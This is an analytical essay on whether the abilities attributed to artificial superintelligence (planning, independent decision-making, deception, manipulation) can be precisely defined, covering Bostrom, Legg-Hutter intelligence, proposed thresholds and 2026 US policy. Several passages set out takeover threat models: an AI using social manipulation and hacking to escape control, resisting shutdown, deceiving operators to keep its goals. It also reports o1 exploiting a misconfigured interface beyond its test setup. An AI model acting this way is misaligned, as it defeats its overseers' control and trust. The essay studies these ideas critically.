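# Artificial superintelligence and the abilities attributed to it: can planning, independent decision-making, deception and manipulation be defined precisely?

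## What superintelligence means and which abilities are said to come with it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive domains. People often confuse it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI of roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. Writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, usually expect a superintelligence to do four things better than any human: plan long series of steps towards a goal, make decisions without waiting for a person's approval, deceive people, and manipulate them into doing what serves its ends. Most arguments that such a system could escape human control use these abilities as premises. Anyone who wants to test for the danger, or forbid it by law, has to know what would count as having them.

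### From Good's machine to Bostrom's definition

The idea is older than the word. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and drew from the definition an argument that later writers have repeated ever since:

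1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human being can.
4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from 1 and 2, but it follows rather cheaply, because the word "all" does the work. The same move delivers other abilities. If planning is an intellectual activity, the ultraintelligent machine out-plans everyone, and if lying well is one, it out-lies everyone. No evidence about machines goes into these conclusions and so none can count against them. Evidence comes in only when somebody wants to call a particular machine ultraintelligent, and must then have checked its planning and its lying along with everything else. (Step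 4 needs a further premise, that better designers outpace the growing difficulty of design, and the definition does nothing to settle that.)

Good's definition, however, leaves open whether an ultraintelligent machine would make decisions independently. He called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, so he saw no contradiction in a docile ultraintelligent machine.

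Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quoted Good's passage and called superhuman intellect "the essence of the Singularity", Vinge's name for the point when such minds arrive. John von Neumann had used the word earlier, apparently to mean ordinary technical progress. Vinge also allowed that a superhuman mind might arise from a computer network that "woke up", in which case it would have no single designer.

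The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern word its standard sense in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. The definition is not limited to machines, and Bostrom discusses genetic selection, the software emulation of whole brains and better-organised institutions as other routes to superintelligence. In the next chapter he writes that superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". He rightly adds that this is still quite vague, and the two definitions differ. A system that outperformed the ordinary adult at virtually everything, but not the best specialists in their own fields, would meet the first definition on one reading but not the second.

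*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews academic papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It quotes a definition by Torres on which a superintelligence could outperform "every possible human in all cognitive domains". It also quotes Thorstad, a critic, who takes the relevant lead over humans to be as large as the lead humans have over mice. The definitions therefore differ in which humans set the standard, how many domains count and how large the lead must be, all of which a test or statute would have to specify.

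### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom tried to make the term less vague by distinguishing three forms of superintelligence. One of these, speed superintelligence, can do everything a human intellect can, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a brain emulation running at ten thousand times human speed, which would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

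A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Bostrom imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with present-day communications and a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time. He sets the threshold relative to the early twenty-first century, and says that humanity might already be approaching superintelligence if the Pleistocene were the baseline. He also warns that such a collective need not be wise and could get a few of the most important questions entirely wrong.

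A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, with a gap at least as large as the one between people and chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, such a mind can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Bostrom admits that the idea is murky because nobody has any experience of intelligence above the human range.

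Bostrom holds that the three forms are equivalent in practice, since any one of them could in time build the others. But they differ in how they affect the four abilities. Extra speed plainly helps with planning. It probably helps less in a live conversation, because the person being persuaded still talks and thinks at the human rate. MegaEarth would invent and plan on an enormous scale, but nobody there decides for the whole planet, and it is hard to say what would count as an independent decision by MegaEarth. A system can therefore meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence even if it is unclear who or what in it makes independent decisions.

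### Six superpowers and four abilities

Bostrom's best-known list of abilities comes in his sixth chapter, on "cognitive superpowers", the skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, gives the six and the use of each:

- Intelligence amplification, for raising the system's own intelligence.
- Strategizing, for reaching far-off goals even when others resist.
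- Social manipulation, for getting free of human control, winning support and steering people towards the actions it wants from them.
- Hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escaping control.
- Technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest.

In Bostrom's list, planning comes under strategizing, and manipulation has its own entry. Deception has no entry but belongs partly under social manipulation, since many ways of winning support involve lying, and partly under strategizing and hacking, where the aim is often concealment. Independent decision-making is not listed either. The list assumes it, since the abilities listed are those an agent with its own aims would find useful. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom does consider superintelligences without that independence,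 such as an "oracle" that only answers questions.

Whether an ability counts as a superpower also depends on the abilities of other nearby agents. The same skill at hacking might be a superpower against one opponent and unremarkable against another, so no test of the system alone could show that it has a superpower.

Bostrom mostly argues for these abilities rather than assuming them, and his argument relies on the first item on the list. He allows that AI systems might have very different skills from one another. But on his account, a system that was good at AI research and bad with people could use its research skill to build the social skill it lacked, so the abilities need not arrive together. The argument depends on the assumption that research skill converts this readily into the other abilities, which is an empirical question.

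In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. A superintelligence is a mind far better than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem, so planning is part of the definition. They argue that independent decision-making would come from the way companies train AI, because rewarding success on hard tasks tends to produce systems that behave as though they want things. Deception and manipulation feature prominently in a fictional scenario about an AI that conceals its activity and works through people.

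The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025 by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is much more cautious. It covers general-purpose AI, of which superintelligence is at most a distant case. It lists planning, autonomous action, deception and persuasion among the capabilities that could help a system undermine human control, and it treats how far any system has them as an empirical question.

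A sentence by the philosopher Leonard Dung (2023), which Bareis and colleagues quote, is more typical of academic papers. Dung writes that dangerous systems "presumably need to be superior to humans" in some strategically important domains, such as general planning, persuasion and hacking. Dung is stating a requirement, not predicting that advanced AI will meet it, although readers may easily take such a list as a forecast.

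| Text | Planning | Independent decision-making | Deception | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Follows from the definition | Not claimed | Follows, if lying is an intellectual activity | Follows on the same condition |
| Bostrom (2014) | Argued: a system good at AI research could acquire it | Taken for granted in the takeover scenario | Argued: hiding its aims pays while the system is weak | Argued in the same way as planning |
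| Dung (2023) | Presumed, as a requirement | Not listed | Not listed | Presumed, as persuasion |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Part of the definition | Argued from how training works | Mostly illustrated by a story | Mostly illustrated by a story |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | Left to evidence | Left to evidence | Left to evidence | Left to evidence |

Bareis and colleagues examined what the academic literature takes for granted. They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024, found 233 contributions, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and off-topic papers. At least two reviewers read each paper. They report that a considerable share of the papers describe AI beyond human control in terms of consciousness, awareness, sentience or autonomy, and that the authors "tend to postulate these circumstances simply as a given". One paper describes AI developing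 motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. The reviewers also found that AGI was "notoriously ill-defined", and that authors moved from discussing AI to AGI to superintelligence as their claims grew bolder.

The reviewers' complaint deserves weight, but their review does not report how many papers assume each property. It covers only journal articles, so it leaves out the books by Bostrom and by Yudkowsky and Soares. It also conflates autonomy with consciousness. A thermostat acts without human approval and nobody thinks it is conscious, so autonomy is a much weaker assumption than sentience. Still, the complaint about independent decision-making, which Good left open and Bostrom's list presupposes, seems to apply to derivative work and classics alike.

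### How the word has loosened

While philosophers were trying to define the term more precisely, companies used it in other ways. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped to start a firm called Safe Superintelligence in 2024, named for what it hopes to build. By February 2025 investors valued it at $30 billion, although it had no product. Meta gave the name to a division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg promised users a "personal superintelligence", meaning a very good assistant. Academic usage varies too. Leggett, in one of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, applies the term to the "corporate market machine", which he considers already better than any human being at manipulating individuals. This has some basis in Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence, but it differs greatly from the idea of a computer that out-thinks everyone at everything.

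The largest change came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". He had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the only consultation the order cites is a poll of his followers on Truth Social, in which 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes preferred "super" to "superior" intelligence. The new name was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) observed in *'Super Intelligence'*.

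The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order renames AI as SI but keeps the definition from an existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can predict, recommend or decide something that affects a real or virtual environment. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Spam filters and film recommendation programs meet the definition. A machine that set its own objectives, which many safety writers fear, would fit rather awkwardly, because the definition describes systems whose objectives are set by humans.

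Agencies adopted the name quickly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology renamed its AI page *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017) within a day or so of the order. By 4 October Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Terrill (2026) wrote in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts considered the term "more aspirational than accurate".

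The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a proper definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. By early December there were no known reports that he had delivered one, though he may have submitted it without publishing it. Wiley expected the proposal to build on a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council in September. Its themes were growth, scientific discovery, model testing, cybersecurity and the avoidance of new international bodies, none of which is a threshold of performance. For now, "super intelligence" in a federal document doesn't specify any level of capability. The federal sense is broad enough to include spam filters, so a bill that used it to ban superintelligence would ban them too.

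### Five terms for measuring an ability

Psychologists and test designers use certain terms to turn a vague word into something that can be checked. Five terms, either taken from theirs or similar to them, are enough here, and each comes with an example from driving.

A capability is what a system can do when testers set it up to do its best. A propensity is how often it does something when nobody specifically asks for it. An examiner can see whether a learner driver is able to park in a tight space when she is concentrating, but can't tell much from that about how often she will speed on an ordinary trip to work.

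A construct is a property that people cannot observe directly and must infer from tests or other evidence. A driver's carefulness is a construct, which insurers infer from accident claims and sudden braking. An operational definition gives a procedure for deciding whether something counts. Most US states, for example, define drunk driving as driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or more, however sober the driver feels. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. A written quiz on road signs has little construct validity as a test of driving skill.

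These distinctions matter for the four abilities. If researchers instruct an AI model to bluff in a card game and it wins, they learn something about its capability to deceive but almost nothing about whether it lies to customers unprompted. The case for danger generally requires a system that is both able to deceive well and disposed to do so, whereas lists like Bostrom's and Dung's concern capability.

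An operational definition is also easy to write. For example, superintelligence could be defined as a score of 95 per cent on some examination. The procedure would be clear, but whether the score reflects general ability is a question of construct validity. Critics cited by Bareis and colleagues argue persuasively that AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, often support a conclusion about only one domain, while their users draw conclusions about intelligence in general. Benchmark names add to the problem. A well-known set of hard questions is called *Humanity's Last Exam*, and was earlier called *Humanity's Last Stand*, but passing it shows only that a model can answer hard questions.

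### Three views

Writers who try to define superintelligence and its abilities fall broadly into three camps. On the one-scale view, intelligence is a single general quantity, and the four abilities follow from having enough of it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have put this quantity into a formula. On the effects view, we should define superintelligence and its abilities by what a system could bring about, regardless of what happens inside it. On the no-scale view, a system can be strong in some abilities and weak in others in ways that no single scale can capture, and words made for human minds may not fit machines.

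## The view that intelligence is one scale from which the abilities follow

The best reason to believe in a single scale of intelligence is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor behind this correlation *g*, for general intelligence. If machines have something comparable, then planning, lying and persuading are different uses of one underlying ability, and a machine with far more of it than any human would be better at all three. Whether AI test scores show such a factor is a statistical question, but nobody has to settle it to state the view exactly.

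In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to state this view exactly. They reviewed definitions of intelligence by Binet, Wechsler, Sternberg and other psychologists, and found that most involve an individual trying to achieve something in surroundings it does not fully know in advance. They condensed these into a working definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, whether a person, a dog or a program.

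### The Legg-Hutter measure

Their formula gives every agent a single number, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

- π is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action.
- μ is an environment. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. Any environment that a computer program could simulate is in the sum, so chess, mazes and stock markets all count.
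- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The program has to be in some language, and a "reference machine", one particular universal computer, fixes which.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.

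There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. IQ tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward preferring the simplest rule.

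The measure ranks easy cases sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularity in any environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low because it is superb in one fairly complex environment and useless in the rest. A crude program that only remembers which actions were rewarded scores higher than Deep Blue.

In an example with a playground slide, an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. An agent that looks only one turn ahead always rests. One that looks two turns ahead climbs, and so collects more reward in this and every environment of the same kind. Planning therefore tends to raise an agent's score, although the formula does not include it.

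Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. At each turn AIXI does three things:

1. It assigns a probability to every computable environment that could have produced its observations so far, starting from the weights 2^(−K) and updating them as evidence comes in.
2. It works out, for every possible course of future actions and responses, the reward to expect on average across those environments.
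3. It takes the first action of the best course, and starts again after the next observation.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general, and the search in step 2 would be infeasible even if one could. AIXI is therefore no use as a design, but it marks the top of the scale. It gives the one-scale view a precise account of what the most intelligent possible agent would do, which Good and Bostrom lacked.

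### How the choice of programming language can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, a specialist (A) and an all-rounder (B). The table shows what each agent earns in each environment, and the weight of each environment in two programming languages.

| Environment | Reward of A | Reward of B | Weight in first language | Weight in second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
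| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/4 (K = 2) | 1/2 (K = 1) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 (K = 3) | 1/16 (K = 4) |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/32 (K = 5) | 1/32 (K = 5) |

In the first language, A scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.25. The same sum gives B about 0.27, so B is the more intelligent agent. In the second language, A scores about 0.47 and B about 0.33, so A is the more intelligent one. Both agents behave as before, and the ranking changes only because the second language describes the first environment more briefly and the second environment at greater length.

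A well-known theorem shows that switching languages changes each K by at most the length of a translator, whatever the environment, because any universal computer can run a translator for any other. The theorem limits changes in the score much less tightly. In the example, no K changes by more than one bit, yet the ranking reverses. A difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

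*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. One construction gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment in which one first action brings a reward of 1 forever and the other brings 0 forever. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. In another construction, any departure from a chosen rule of behaviour brings zero reward ever after. This can bring any computable rule, including "do nothing", arbitrarily close to the top score. AIXI itself, built with one reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter helped define, is "entirely subjective".

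These reference machines could be dismissed as unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had already proposed allowing only simple ones. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that machines like theirs are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. A machine is simple only relative to the language used to describe it, so, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, the restriction only pushes the choice back to another reference machine. The rigging also requires only a small change. Making the programs for all the other environments about ten bits longer is enough to cut their weights to a thousandth of what they were.

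*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a better reply, which works for prediction. It argues that the choice of machine matters only when data are short, and that it hardly affects a predictor that starts with a large body of prior knowledge. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves a related result for an idealised predictor trained on a dataset: its average excess error goes to zero as the dataset grows. A predictor receives data that can correct its mistakes whatever it predicts, but an agent that starts out almost certain that leaving its routine means disaster will never leave it, and so never finds out that it was wrong. Researchers can make such an agent explore more, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this alleviates the problem, but the score still depends on the reference machine as much as before.

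A recent reply, Hernández-Orallo's *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), gives up on a neutral reference machine and uses a language model instead, so that "simple" means easy to express given what human culture already contains. Test takers must continue a sequence. "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" is an easy item because a short English phrase, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", generates it. An item's difficulty in bits depends on how improbable the shortest such phrase is under the reference model, given the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the model needs to carry it out. Hernández-Orallo gave a first set of items to twelve language models. Success fell as estimated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79, and the models' ability scores had a correlation of 0.76 with an established index of AI capability. A reference model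 with only 14 billion parameters was enough to rate the difficulty of items that were too hard for the strongest model tested.

This is good evidence that a complexity-based scale can predict performance. But the scale now depends openly on human culture, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid, and continuing a sequence doesn't involve acting, planning or dealing with other people. An earlier paper, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), stayed closer to the original and tested agents in randomly generated environments. These tests involved acting, but the environments were tiny artificial programs. A legislator who wanted to put a Legg-Hutter threshold in a statute would have to name a reference machine as well as a number, and justify choosing that machine over others.

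Some critics object to favouring simple environments at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes a definition based on performance in decision-making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that the score also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter don't mind this, because they care only how well a system works. They give the same reply to the objection that an impossibly large table of stored answers could pass any test of behaviour. Their position is consistent, but nobody would fear a machine that needed a century for each move, however high its score.

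### Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), which Legg and Hutter wrote with twelve others, mostly at Google DeepMind, uses the measure much more loosely. It takes from the formula the idea of a continuum, with human-level AGI some way along it, ASI far beyond that, and AIXI at the end. The paper describes its use of the score as "not literal" and acknowledges that the choice of reference machine may cause real trouble in practice. It assigns no score to AGI or ASI because its argument requires only a large gap between them. It defines AGI by comparison with the median human and ASI by comparison with a very large number of experts.

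An ASI, on their account, must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. It must do so in virtually every domain of human activity, and it should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. This standard is much higher than the usual one of greatly exceeding human performance. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would supply 200,000 years of labour, and an ASI working ten times faster would have to do better within a year.

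The definition specifies 2010 technology because human performance is a moving baseline: people with better tools and textbooks can do more. In the extreme case, humans could match any superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer. Experts with 2010 technology could not do that in ten years. Genewein and colleagues also consider calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They reject this partly because it sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one, and partly because it could lead people to forget that humans would still have to decide which results are worth having.

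A fixed baseline has an advantage over Bostrom's "best current human minds", because a law that relied on it would not change its meaning every year. But it is hard to test, since nobody can recruit the 20,000 experts or remove what they have learned since 2010. The nearest substitute is a problem that people have long tried and failed to solve, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. In a later revision of their paper, Genewein and colleagues cite refutations of it produced by AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. These may well meet the standard for one problem. But the definition covers virtually all domains, and most of them, such as running a hospital or negotiating a treaty, have no list of well-known unsolved problems to test against.

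They insist that even an ASI would not be all-powerful, and list its constraints. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and computation uses energy. A drug trial or an economy runs at its own speed unless someone can simulate it accurately. Building things takes time and materials. Measurements are never perfectly precise, so some events stay unpredictable, and some problems are intractable or have no general method of solution. They admit that we can seldom tell from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

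For the four abilities, it matters at least as much that there is a limit to how well a task can be done. No intelligence, however great, can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play on both sides always ends in a draw. How far a system could surpass the best human planners or persuaders is an open question in each case. A system that is "better than any human" could be far better at planning a supply chain but only slightly better at persuading a stubborn person to hand over his savings.

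### An attempt at a statistical threshold

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, does offer numbers. The name alludes to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they command. Chojecki's scale has ten axes, among them autonomy, planning, memory and economic throughput, and combines them into one index. Superintelligence is its highest level. The central condition for reaching that level works as follows:

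1. Testers sort a fixed set of tasks into families and give them to the AI system and to teams of human experts (or the best existing automated system) under the same conditions.
2. For each family, they subtract the experts' average score from the system's.
3. They divide the result by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance.
4. The system passes the family if the answer is at least some number announced in advance. Chojecki's example is 2, a common cut-off for statistical significance.
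5. It must pass at least 95 per cent of the families.

(The formal statement also requires a pass in every family, which would make the figure 100 per cent. Chojecki notices this and keeps the 95 per cent "as a reminder".)

Unlike the DeepMind bar, this definition is operational, because two laboratories with the same tasks could follow it and compare results. But it tests how sure we can be that a system is better than the experts, while every definition of superintelligence since Bostrom's requires it to be *much* better. Suppose a system beats the experts by an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the differences on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.02, so the margin is 0.5 standard errors and the system fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.005, so the margin is 2 standard errors and the same system passes. Setting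 a minimum size for the difference would fix this.

Five further conditions cover accelerating self-improvement, coordination, cost, innovation and a large jump in the overall index. Some fit the ordinary concept of superintelligence badly. For example, a system that outclassed every expert at everything but had stopped improving itself would not qualify, which seems wrong.

Chojecki's scale also only partly fits the one-scale view. He takes a geometric mean of the axes, so a zero on any one of them makes the index zero, whereas in the Legg-Hutter sum a good result in one environment makes up for a bad result in another. He also measures planning and autonomy separately instead of deriving them from general intelligence, and he has no axis for deception or manipulation. The planning axis measures the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before, and the autonomy axis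 measures how many actions the system takes without interruption, up to a cap.

### From the scale to the abilities

Even a perfect scale would leave the step from a high score to the four abilities. The argument for that step usually runs together two conclusions, and it helps to write it out:

1. A system high on the scale can achieve goals in a very wide range of environments.
2. In many environments the best way to achieve a goal is to plan ahead, to act without waiting for permission, to mislead someone, or to manipulate someone.
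3. So the system is able to do these things, and to do them well.
4. The system has lasting goals of its own.
5. For almost any lasting goal, it helps to stay switched on, to keep the goal unchanged and to gain resources, and people may get in the way.
6. So the system will in fact plan, act without permission, deceive and manipulate, unless something makes this a bad bet.

Steps 1 to 3 are about what a system can do, while steps 4 to 6 are about what it tends to do. The later steps therefore need a premise about goals that is not in the first three.

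The capability half of this view is most persuasive as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, with intelligence consisting of predicting the world and steering it. A driver on the way to the airport predicts that a light is about to change, and steers by finding a series of turns that ends at the terminal. On this account, deception needs no extra faculty, because a deceiver predicts what somebody will believe after hearing each of several possible statements and picks the one that serves the deceiver's goal. Manipulation works the same way on a person's choices, and planning is steering over many steps. A machine that was superb at predicting and steering everything except people would need a special explanation.

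The Legg-Hutter formula supports this conclusion less than one might expect. Total failure in an environment of complexity K lowers an agent's score by at most 2^(−K). For K = 100 that is roughly 10⁻³⁰, and a program that simulates a human being realistically must be far longer than 100 bits. An agent could therefore come extremely close to the top score and still be very bad at dealing with people. Genewein and colleagues point out that even AIXI is best only on average, and some other agent may do better in a particular environment. So the formula does not entail step 3 for abilities that matter only in complicated environments, such as deceiving and manipulating humans.

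Defenders can answer that no system anyone could build would show such a pattern. A system must be good at learning from experience to succeed in a vast number of simple environments, and the same ability would let it learn about people. I think this is likely, because language models picked up a great deal about human behaviour from the same training that taught them arithmetic. But the argument then depends on a testable claim about how learning generalises, and very little on the definition of intelligence.

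Treating everything as steering also makes the abilities harder to tell apart. A doctor warning a patient about smoking and a swindler are both steering, because each predicts how the listener will react and chooses words that lead to a desired outcome. Better prediction makes either more effective. The one-scale view can explain why a very intelligent system would be capable of deception and manipulation, but it doesn't distinguish a lie from a warning, or manipulation from honest persuasion. Anyone drafting a test or a law would need another source for that distinction.

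### What the argument assumes about goals

Step 5 is the thesis of instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, without special precautions, even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, because it couldn't win games while it was off. It would also try to gain resources and protect its goals from alteration. Bostrom generalised the point in *Superintelligence*, arguing that whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps its present goals, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. A system that is still weak, and expects people to change its goals if they learn of them, therefore has a reason to deceive people about those goals.

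The thesis is convincing, but only for some kinds of goal. A system whose goal concerns only its answer to the present question gains little from surviving afterwards. A system whose goal includes having its operators' informed approval works against that goal by deceiving them. Bostrom himself holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). Writers usually cite this to show that a superintelligence need not be kind, but it also shows that we cannot tell from a system's high position on the scale whether it has the lasting, open-ended goals that step 4 requires.

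In the Legg-Hutter framework, the environment sets the goal by handing out rewards, and the agent collects as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter put the rewards outside the agent's control because an agent that controlled them could give itself the maximum and do nothing else. The score sums the agent's performance across environments, some of which reward lying and some honesty, and a high scorer has to cope with both. The score therefore measures how well a system pursues goals that it receives from outside. It does not show what the system would pursue without rewards, or whether it would pursue anything. It also does not measure independent decision-making, because the agent chooses every action from the start and the framework has no step at which a person could approve or refuse one.

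Yudkowsky and Soares try to fill the gap by arguing that training on hard tasks produces systems that behave as though they want things. One of their examples is OpenAI's 2024 test of its o1 model. The model had to retrieve a hidden string from a server, but a fault in the test had kept the server from starting. Without being told to, o1 scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed out the string. This is good evidence that training can produce systems that pursue a goal resourcefully and by unplanned means. But OpenAI had supplied the goal, and the pursuit ended with the task. Step 4 also requires evidence that such systems carry goals from one task to the next, and keep to them when their operators want something else.

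## The view that superintelligence should be defined by what it could do

Supporters of the effects view define superintelligence, and each of its abilities, by what a system could cause. Their reason is that lawmakers who want to ban dangerous machines have little need to settle what goes on inside them. If a system could take over a country's government, the people living there would be in danger whether or not the system understood what it was doing.

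Lawmakers already define some dangerous things by what they can do. US federal law counts a weapon as a firearm if it expels a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or can readily be converted to do so. A jury can apply this definition without knowing any chemistry. Defining superintelligence by its effects could similarly let a court decide whether a system qualifies without first deciding what intelligence is.

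Legg and Hutter also judge a system purely by its behaviour, but mostly in environments that have nothing to do with people. The effects view covers only the actual world and the outcomes in it that people have reason to fear, which is a large advantage for anyone writing a safety threshold.

On this view, whether a system counts as a superintelligence depends on what it could do, not on its internal workings. Researchers may still study those workings for evidence of what the system would do, much as a doctor studies a scan for evidence of how a patient will fare.

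### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a version of this view into a bill, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write rules and approve new systems. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

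In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the time of the announcement, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways, and a system need meet only one definition. The first covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

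Only the disempowerment clause expresses the effects view. The performance clause compares a system with humans, as Bostrom's definition does, but without his requirement that the system be *greatly* better.

The sponsors seem to have tightened the performance clause before they introduced the bill. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the introduced version as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, so a system that only equals people would no longer qualify. "Most" is also stricter than "a broad range", but it requires counting domains. If a system beats people in six domains out of ten, and a developer's lawyer persuades the court to split each of the other four into three, the system now beats people in six out of eighteen and is legal. It is also unclear which people set the standard, since a system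 could beat the ordinary adult in most domains and lose to a specialist in nearly all of them.

The words "can easily be modified" in the summary, like "readily" in the firearms law, stop a developer from evading the ban by releasing a crippled version that buyers can repair in an afternoon. But the summary doesn't specify who must find the modification easy, and a change that is easy for a laboratory with thousands of chips may be impossible for a hobbyist.

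The disempowerment clause is not purely about effects, because it includes the word "plan". A court must therefore decide whether a system plans, which is the kind of question the effects view was supposed to avoid. But if the word were removed, the clause would cover badly written software that could crash the world's power grids by accident. The reference to the US government is also awkward, because people might say that a persistent rumour "undermines" the government, whereas overthrowing it is a plausible step towards disempowering humanity. The drafters presumably meant undermining on a scale that threatens humanity, and the text would be safer if it required that.

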